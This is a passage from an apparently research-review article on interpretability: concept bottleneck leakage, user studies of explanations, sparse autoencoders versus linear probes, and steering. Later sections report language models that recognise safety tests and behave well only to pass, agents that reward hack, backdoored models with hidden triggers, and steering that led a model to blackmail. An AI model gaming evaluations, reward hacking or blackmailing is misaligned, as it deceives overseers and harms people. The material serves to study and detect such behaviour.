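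Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent properties were present, but the model had concept scores for only two of them. When exactly one of those two is present, the answer depends on the third, so a classifier given only the two correct labels can't determine it. That classifier reached an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two properties also contained information about the third.

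### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each concept they calculate

leakage = (I(predicted concept, answer) − I(true concept, answer)) ÷ H(answer)

and count negative results as 0. I is mutual information and H is the total uncertainty about the answer. Suppose there are four equally common species, two of them with red wings. Identifying the species takes 2 bits, and the true value of "red wings" supplies 1. If the model's score is 0.62 for one red-winged species, 0.68 for the other and 0.1 for the remaining two, it supplies 1.5 bits. The leakage is (1.5 − 1) ÷ 2, or 0.25. A second score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones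 do.

Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, and both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the correct ones, one model kept its task accuracy, while the other's fell by 67 percentage points. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and how much such corrections hurt performance ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

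A low leakage score does not show that the concepts explain the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of artificial benchmarks, compares leakage in four designs using a single seed. One design scores almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Leakage estimates also depend on the tools used. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their own measure depended on which classifier they used to calculate it.

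### Rounding the scores to yes or no

The most direct remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before the decision part receives it. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with graded scores were accurate even when the concepts were irrelevant to the answer. Rounding lowered their accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from irrelevant concepts.

Even after rounding, mistakes can carry information about the digit. In the collection without fours, every "yes" for "is a 4" is a mistake, and nines may cause more of these mistakes than zeros. Many such concepts together can reveal a lot, even if each reveals little. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless, random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than they had expected.

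How much rounding hurts performance depends on how complete the list of concepts is. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent designs on three image collections. The models in the third column use graded scores or vectors.

| Images | Yes-or-no concepts | Graded concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
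| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

Rounding barely reduced accuracy for the birds. PartImageNet, however, has only 40 concepts for 158 classes of object, and a classifier given the correct value of all 40 was right 12% of the time. The graded models were right 71 to 75% of the time, so most of their accuracy comes from information that is not in the concept labels. Some of that information may be about the concepts, such as how large a part looks, but a person who checked the labels would find every concept correct and still not know why the model chose its answer.

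### Letting other information through

Developers can give the extra information its own channel instead of blocking it. They add unnamed neurons next to the named ones, hoping to keep the extra information out of the named scores. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on the task with three properties, but the unnamed neuron did not reliably pick up the missing property and sometimes also carried information about the two named properties.

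*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong aim. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be too inaccurate to use. Models should instead be judged by whether corrections still work. Developers can encourage this by adding a third term to the joint loss, the error in the decision after every concept is set to its correct value.

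Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the birds with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed neurons. The model identified 73.3% of the species correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without unnamed neurons. It detected the concepts about as well as that model and gained more from corrections. Of the five neurons with the largest weights in the decision for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same in both models, almost as many as in two copies of the plain model trained with different seeds (4.5). Without the extra term, only 2.0 were the same.

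This is good evidence that the model uses the named concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that they explain its decisions. Five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the gain of 26 percentage points must have come from something other than the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial but still considers them useful. Parisini and colleagues describe a case where a partial explanation could do harm. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model's score for tumour grade also encodes that information, a doctor who corrects the grade will change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

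*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a position between the two. It accepts extra information about the answer if developers control it, but rejects any leakage from one concept into another. It would therefore allow unnamed neurons but not the tampered tumour grade.

Concept embedding models mix the extra information into the concepts themselves. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", along with a score s. The decision part receives

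s × v⁺ + (1 − s) × v⁻

A person corrects the concept by setting s to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors. But v⁺ depends on the image. If it is (1, 0.2) for one red-winged species and (1, 0.9) for another, the model can still use the second number to tell the species apart after the correction. Corrections therefore work well in these models despite the leakage, so their success isn't evidence that leakage is low. Alshami and colleagues found that concept embeddings had the highest accuracy of any bottleneck model they compared on PartImageNet, at 75%. In *Measuring What Matters*, concept embeddings had a leakage score of 0.098, compared with 0.052 for the plain model.

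### What the scores respond to

A concept score can also be wrong because it responds to something other than the concept. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps for "wing pattern" and found that they covered the whole bird. But saliency maps are an uncertain guide, as the first section explained, and Alshami and colleagues show that the results depend heavily on the method used to draw them. On the bird photographs, 26 to 40% of the map fell inside the right body part with one method and 53 to 68% with another. On Pascal-Part, where the parts are small, the share was no more than 10% with any method.

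Altered pictures provide better evidence. Alshami and colleagues tested the bird models on artificial images in which one attribute of a species had been swapped for another, such as a different wing colour. The models detected the new attribute only 28 to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance, although most of them had a concept accuracy of 95 or 96% on ordinary photographs. The likely reason is that the majority vote gives every bird of a species the same labels, so a network can do well by recognising the species first and then listing its concepts. The concepts would then follow from the decision that is supposed to be based on them.

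### Concepts proposed by a language model

Labelling thousands of pictures for a hundred concepts is expensive, and experts may not know which concepts a task needs. Since 2023 many developers have used a language model to list the concepts. A second model, usually CLIP, then scores how well each concept fits each picture, so nobody has to label the pictures. Others use the directions in a sparse autoencoder as the concepts and name them afterwards.

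A concept's name may not match what the model detects. To test this, Alshami and colleagues took the image regions that a concept responded to and measured how similar they were across pictures. The average similarity was low in all five models they tested that were built without concept labels. In one of these, SALF-CBM, which gets its concepts from a language model, similarity was low for every concept on both collections with small parts. The result depends on the maps that pick out the regions, so it can't show that the names are wrong, but it gives no reason to trust them.

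Two other tests of whether each concept had a single meaning gave conflicting results. Most concepts seemed to mix several meanings when a language model described the regions, but to have only one when a vision model grouped the regions by appearance. Alshami and colleagues prefer the vision-model test because its results match earlier studies of users.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can leak extra information, giving the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces scores with captions. A multimodal model writes several captions for the picture, and a separately trained classifier receives only these captions. This leaves no decimals to carry a hidden signal, and the concepts are phrases that anyone can read.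 The captions can still be wrong, and the model that writes them is still opaque.

### A crowded field without a common test

In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models and found no standard way to measure leakage or to check that a concept score responds to the right thing. Over 80% of the papers deal only with images. Few tested the models with users, and those that did often asked whether the concept names made sense, not whether people could use the explanations to make decisions or find faults.

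Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, rated ten designs on six criteria, including leakage, response to corrections and robustness to small changes in the input. The original model met none of the criteria, and no design met all six. They also describe attacks that alter an image to change the concepts the model reports, and therefore the explanation a user sees, without changing the model's decision.

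### Language models with a concept layer

Bottlenecks work less well for language models than for bird classifiers. A person can describe a bird with 112 concepts, but the next word of a text can depend on almost anything that came before. A model that had only scores for topic, tone and politeness could not complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that strict bottlenecks often lower performance for this reason.

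The survey describes a design that adds an unnamed pathway beside the concept layer. The model could also send a concept such as "toxic" through this pathway, so turning the concept off in the concept layer would change nothing. Adversarial training reduces this risk. A second network is trained to recover the concepts from the unnamed pathway, and the pathway is trained to prevent it from doing so.

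*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents the largest attempt so far, a language model called Steerling. Its concept layer has more than 100,000 concepts, and its developers want to reach millions. Such a long list is less likely to omit an important concept, but nobody can read 100,000 scores for every word, and it leaves a lot of room for leakage. If a modest number of random concepts can describe handwritten digits, 100,000 badly named ones might describe a text well enough to predict the next word.

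A language model of this kind could therefore perform as well as an ordinary one even if its concept names meant little. Developers could check by training a second version with the same number of random concepts, much as Korznikov and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders. If the version with real concepts predicted text no better, its performance would not be evidence that the names are meaningful. Developers could also switch off the unnamed pathway, where there is one, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Knab and colleagues leave open whether a model that generates text can offer the same guarantees as one that classifies pictures, and whether its concepts should explain the finished text or each step in writing it.

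## Do concept explanations help people understand a model?

To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers have to test what people can do after reading it. Measures of faithfulness can't show this, because a faithful explanation can be useless to its reader. A complete list of a network's weights leaves nothing out, but nobody could use it to guess how the network will classify the next photograph. Readers' opinions can't show it either, because an explanation can be easy to follow and still be wrong. "It has a hooked beak" sounds reasonable to a birdwatcher even if the network didn't use the beak.

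According to Poeta and colleagues, concept explanations can help users notice a model's biases and improve the model.

### Predicting the model's next answer

In the standard test, people study some of a model's answers together with explanations, then predict its answers to new inputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this test with 1,150 online participants, 723 of whom passed the screening. Each participant studied five pictures with the model's answers, predicted its answers for seven new pictures, and repeated this twice. Some saw explanations while studying and others did not. Nobody saw explanations while predicting, because an explanation can give away the answer without teaching anything about the model. For each round, the researchers calculated

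usefulness = accuracy after studying with explanations ÷ accuracy after studying without them

and combined the three rounds into one score. The first task used a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. The model was wrong about half of the pictures, so participants who relied on their own knowledge of dogs would predict only half of its answers. The second task used leaves from two plant families, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes.

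| Task | Last round, no explanations | Last round, best method | Usefulness of best method | Methods significantly better than none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 84.1% | 1.34 | 3 of 6 |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 86.3% | 1.13 | 3 of 6 |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 58.2% | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |

Another group studied heat maps unrelated to the model. The usefulness of these maps was between 0.94 and 1.02, so the gains in the first two tasks did not come simply from having more to look at.

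Faithfulness did not predict usefulness. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by how far the model's score fell when they removed the highlighted pixels, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. They suspect that the methods failed on the foxes because a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for, as with the elephant's flank in the first section. Across the three tasks, heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, though three tasks are too few to rule out other causes. A concept such as "large ears" could supply the missing information, but the experiment did not test this because all six methods produced heat maps.

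Many studies of concept explanations test whether people can recognise a concept, which is easier than predicting the model's answers. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and described the concepts they recognised. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 participants judged whether sets of images showed an interpretable concept. People need to recognise a concept before they can use it, but someone who recognises "ski pants" may still be unable to predict when the model will answer "shovel".

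### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, gave 125 people a prediction test with concepts. The explanations were weighted sums, such as

bedroom = 4.2 × bed − 1.5 × coffee table + 1.3 × sky − 1.3 × sofa + …

Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a picture, and the interface calculated the scores for four types of scene. They then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

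| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people found | Median time per picture | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25%. Participants scored slightly higher with concepts than with examples, but the difference was small compared with the standard deviations of their scores, which were 22 to 30 percentage points.

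The test was also easier than the one with huskies and wolves, because the explanations stayed on the screen. The researchers calculated the concept groups' predictions from the concepts they ticked, and used only pictures for which the correct ticks led to the model's answer. Anyone who ticked every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100%. The errors came from people misjudging which concepts were in a picture, so the test didn't measure whether they understood how the model combines them.

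When participants could choose the length of an explanation, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32. They base this limit mainly on people's preferences, since predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8. Existing methods supply far more concepts, from 112 in the bird bottleneck models to more than 100,000 in Steerling.

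### Explanations that change with the example pictures

Ramaswamy and colleagues also explained the same scene classifier using two different collections of labelled pictures. With the first collection, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With the second, they were a plaything and a road. The researchers then used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons with each collection, and 60 received very different labels. One neuron was labelled a pool-table detector with the first collection and a horse detector with the second.

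The CAVs also differed between the two collections. For 32 concepts, their average cosine similarity was below 0.1, although the CAVs could detect their concepts well. Some of this difference may be harmless, because many directions can separate the same two groups of activations. But a reader given "plaything and road" as the explanation for a hockey arena learns more about the pictures than about the classifier. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using pictures similar to those the model was trained on.

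A concept can also be harder to learn than the class it is supposed to explain. Explaining "bathroom" in terms of "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network first detects these objects and then infers the room. If it can recognise bathrooms more reliably than toilets, that account is doubtful. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared concepts and classes using average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with the concept or class above those without it. The median was 7.6% for general visual concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

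The comparison favours the scenes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear classifier applied to a network's activations. "Bathroom" and "toilet" were also close, at 43.3% and 39.9%. The result is a reason to check each concept before using it in an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the network ignores the harder concepts.

### Finding a fault nobody has mentioned

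People often want an explanation to reveal a fault they don't already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants examined a classifier for dog breeds and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using it. Some classifiers relied on an irrelevant cue planted in the training pictures. The researchers warned one group that such cues might be present and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

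| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, heat maps and TCAV made people less confident in it, but not enough to reject it. The training pictures lowered the sound model's rating as much as the flawed model's, so they seem to have made people more cautious in general.

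TCAV tests only the concepts that someone supplies, so users need to suspect a flaw before they can test for it. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays and made it rely on a hospital's tag in the images. TCAV detected this reliance when they tested a concept for the tag, but when they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the scores for the flawed and sound networks did not differ significantly. TCAV had difficulty detecting reliance on background blur even when they tested for it.

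With automatically found concepts, nobody has to suspect the cue in advance. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested such concepts on a network that distinguished two invented animals made of blocks. Leg position defined each animal, but the network had also learned to use the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks. Participants judged whether the network used each of five attributes. The results covered 192 people after exclusions.

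People shown automatically found concepts were right 32% of the time, compared with 81% for those shown only pictures sorted by the network's output. Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. About four-fifths of the concept group thought the background mattered, although it had no consistent effect on the network. Each concept appeared as a set of pictures with highlighted regions, which often covered the whole animal. The animal's colour, shape and leg position occupy the same pixels, so people could not tell which one the concept referred to.

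Sixt and colleagues designed the animals to have this overlap and predicted that the concepts would do worse. The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). The study is therefore strong evidence against showing concepts as highlighted regions when several properties overlap, but weaker evidence against concepts with clear names.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader pessimism, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the cue is unknown. Its evidence is a score for comparing explanation methods, but people may not notice the differences that the score measures. People may also see a cue without treating it as a problem. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants did not seem to care whether a concept explanation suggested that the AI had used the background of a scene.

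### Trust and correct reliance

An explanation can make people follow a model more often without improving their decisions. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right in 70 cases out of 100. Without explanations, a user accepts 60 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts 68 right answers and 28 wrong ones. Agreement with the model rises from 80% to 96%, but the user still makes 70 correct decisions, because the eight additional right answers accepted are offset by eight additional wrong ones.

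Explanations can make people trust a model too much or too little. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on predictions, including incorrect ones. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes an image-classification study in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate the system's accuracy. But it also describes a study of stock-price predictions in which explanations made people better at judging whether the model was right.

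According to *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), evidence that concept bottleneck models are effective is very limited. The paper's own studies used fraudulent emails, which are familiar to people but have partly subjective emotional cues, and two species of sparrow, which are less familiar but can be compared by visible features. Inaccurate concepts appeared to reduce users' trust in the model, which helps when the model's answer is also wrong but can lead users to reject a correct answer.

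*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied what people do when they can change a model's concept scores. Experts made fewer changes as the study went on, which the paper interprets as a sign that they had learned how the model behaves. They might instead have grown tired of checking. Asking them to predict the model's answers at the end would help to distinguish these explanations, since only people who had learned its behaviour should be able to do so. Lay participants with an accurate model mostly changed concepts to explore their effects, and their recall of the concepts eventually improved.

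### Language models in place of readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model in place of human participants. In *ConSim* (2025), by Poché and colleagues, the language model receives a description of a text-classification task and example texts with a classifier's answers, then predicts the classifier's answers to new texts. Only some prompts include concept explanations. *ConSim* compares concepts from NMF, PCA, sparse autoencoders and other methods with a baseline that treats each neuron as a concept.

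*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) objects that the language model can make its predictions without using the explanations. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative with 95% accuracy, and the language model is equally accurate. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 90% of reviews even if the language model ignores every explanation. Even a perfect explanation could then add only about 10 percentage points. The husky experiment limited this problem by including many of its classifier's mistakes, which a reader can't predict just by knowing the right answer.

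A language model can also read a thousand concepts without fatigue, so its success does not show that a person could use them. The same caution applies to results from AI agents that used natural language autoencoders to audit a model.

### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

The strongest positive result comes from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's hidden layers for concepts that strong players did not already know, then tried to teach those concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

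AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations along the continuation it preferred and along weaker ones. They then searched for a direction with few nonzero entries along which the preferred continuation scored higher at each step. Such a direction might represent the idea behind that continuation.

They kept only directions that passed two tests. For the first, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It had to improve more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the second, activations from AlphaZero's games had to reconstruct the direction better than activations from human games did. This removed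 27.1% of the remaining directions.

Each grandmaster first attempted about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them and attempted new puzzles. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the final stage was a prediction test like the one with huskies and wolves.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
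|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from solving 25% of the puzzles to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice work. Of the puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster solved none of four before the lesson and two of four afterwards. But Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what these puzzles have in common, so the players may have learned something that nobody can yet describe.

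Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the players improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, a variation that implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published error. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but four players are too few to show how well the method would work for others, and the researchers call their study a proof of concept.

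The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. The new puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The lessons may have taught the players to look for surprising moves in general, though Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who already do so routinely. All four grandmasters studied positions chosen for their concepts, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. A second group of grandmasters could study random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the earlier version of the program did, and then try the same puzzles.

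## Do these methods do better than simpler tools in practice?

An explanation can be accurate and helpful but still not worth the effort, because a simpler tool might have done the same job. Researchers therefore compare these methods with simpler baselines on tasks that people would want done anyway, such as detecting dangerous requests, changing a model's behaviour or finding out what went wrong in training. They have made the most comparisons with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because SAEs take a lot of computing power to train and many researchers had high hopes for them.

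### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests from users. Their baseline was a linear probe, which can use every number in the activation and so may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE features, such as ones for danger or violence, to avoid this and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

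The task was deliberately hard. Some harmful requests were embedded in a jailbreak, text meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for the number of words in it, so a probe could not succeed just by looking for dangerous words. The final test used other collections of prompts, along with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

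The linear probe, applied to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature did not fit the training data well. A probe with about 20 SAE features did, and it also did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

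SAEs lose information, which is part of the problem. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by about 0.001 on the training data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the unfamiliar prompts. If only the third number in the activation (3, 2, 0.5) reflects harmful intent, an SAE that rebuilds the activation as (3, 2, 0) removes less than 2% of its squared length, but no probe can recover the intent from the result.

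Smith and colleagues give other possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, especially since it depends on the judgement of whoever labelled the prompts. The SAE may also represent accidental differences as clearly as real ones, in which case limiting the number of features doesn't protect against using the accidental ones. The experiment can't show which of these explanations is correct.

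The SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in their test data. In an early version of the test, one of the best SAE features for separating the two groups responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format before the final comparison. The linear probe would probably have learned the same shortcuts, so some of its near-perfect score is due to the SAE, even though the probe did better in the comparison.

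### Little data, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs

A single task might happen to suit linear probes, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they found the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on the top 16 or 128. The baselines were five kinds of probe on the original activations, including linear probes, small neural networks and a method that compares each input with its nearest neighbours.

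Someone who tries many SAEs and reports the one that did best on the test examples will often seem to beat the baseline by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by imitating a practitioner, who has to choose a method using separate validation examples before seeing the test. Suppose the scores on one task are:

| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary probe | 0.90 | 0.89 |
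| SAE probe | 0.91 | 0.87 |

A practitioner without SAEs scores 0.89, while one who also has the SAE probe chooses it because it did better in validation, and scores 0.87. Having an extra tool can therefore make the result worse. With plenty of balanced data, choosing probes this way meant using an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

The researchers had expected SAEs to be more useful under difficult conditions. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The procedure then chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but average performance did not improve. They also gave wrong labels to as many as half the examples. Because validation examples would be misleading here, they compared one SAE probe directly with a linear probe and again found no advantage for the SAE.

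Eight tasks tested the probes on altered inputs, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and SAE probes often did worse than linear ones. Irrelevant features were part of the reason, and the feature labels made it possible to find and remove them. In a task about detecting the phrase "living room", the eight best features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Using only the feature that a language model judged most relevant raised AUROC on the altered text by 0.024, and by 0.052 on a second task.

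An earlier study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology. Their SAE probe used each feature's highest activation in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is scattered over many words. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method can beat a probe on a single token, but generally doesn't beat a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Much of the advantage seems to have come from reading the whole prompt, which doesn't require an SAE.

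### Probes as monitors

The same experiments are good evidence for linear probes. A probe reuses activations the model computes anyway and adds little more than a dot product, so a company can run one on every conversation. In January 2026 János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes were helping to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. Probes trained on short prompts had at first done badly on long ones, so the team had to develop new designs.

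A probe that scores well in a test can still raise mostly false alarms in use. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are harmful, and a probe catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Its AUROC would be above 0.99, but it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one in eleven flagged prompts would be harmful. A probe is therefore most useful as a low-compute first filter that sends suspicious conversations to a slower monitor, such as a language model that reads the whole exchange. Kramár and colleagues recommend this combination.

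Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) extends probing to AI agents that exploit flaws in how their work is scored instead of doing the task. The researchers found a clear signal in the activations that accompanies this behaviour and built probes that detect it in real time. Because Goodfire sells interpretability tools, it would be valuable for outsiders to compare the probes with other methods, particularly a monitor that reads only the agent's actions and written reasoning.

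### Steering compared with asking

The simplest way to change a language model's behaviour is to ask for the change in the prompt. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared prompting and fine-tuning with many ways of steering Gemma 2 models towards a given concept. A language model judged whether each response contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Prompting did best, fine-tuning came next, and steering with SAE features was not competitive.

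Prompting has an advantage in such a comparison because the concepts have names that a prompt can use. It is less useful when the instruction itself would change the behavior being studied. For example, a safety tester may want to know how a model behaves when it doesn't treat the situation as a test, but telling it "this is not a test" may make it more likely to do so.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic met this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features,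 despite years of work on them, did not beat it.

This is one of the clearest practical successes for methods that change activations, and it used one of the simplest of them. The 8% is hard to interpret because steering might cause bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead to blackmail. Suppressing the words was therefore not enough to change the behaviour, which is some evidence that the vectors did not work only by blocking words. But the result also depends on which vector the tester picks.

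A direction that detects hidden behaviour may be useless for steering. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 language models trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger. They built a probe direction from the questions used by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose simple probes had detected a trigger almost perfectly (see the first section). Steering along this direction worked no better than along random ones. A direction made from the trigger itself did better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model would not know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

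### Choosing a feature to steer with

One possible reason for the poor steering results is that researchers chose the wrong features. They usually pick a feature by its label, which describes what activates it. In a study presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, Xu Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs and found only a weak rank correlation, about 0.3, between how interpretable an SAE's features were and how well they steered.

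Two features with nearly the same label can have different effects. In May 2026 Anthropic described two transcoder features that respond to the word "green" and directly promote words related to green. Both are active when a model reads a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changes nothing. The second feature mostly feeds later features for web colour codes. When the question asks for the code for green, inhibiting it changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

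The researchers then tested whether such connections help to predict which feature will steer. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from descriptions that contained different kinds of information. The score was

normalised rank = (rank given to the right feature − 1) ÷ (number of candidates − 1)

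which is 0 for a perfect choice and averages 0.5 for guessing.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual description, in the first row, is barely better than guessing. With five candidates, it would put the right feature at position 2.8 on average, compared with 3 for guessing. Adding the other information improves this to 2.4. Ten groups are a small sample. The features in each group were also chosen because they look alike, so labels may work better where the candidates differ more. But an investigator often has to choose among features that look alike.

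In one such case, several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to concern desperation. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of talking about it, and only that feature made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers strengthened it.

Suppressing a feature can also backfire. In an experiment described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing features for security risk made the model more aggressive. Such features might make a model more careful when it notices a risk. If so, an engineer who suppressed them to make the model safer would instead make it less careful.

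### Neurons that need no training

SAEs, probes and steering vectors require a training run or a set of labelled examples, but a model's own neurons require neither. In part 2 of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap tested whether this makes neurons a practical alternative in open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them, their automatic descriptions, and the words they promoted according to the Jacobian lens.

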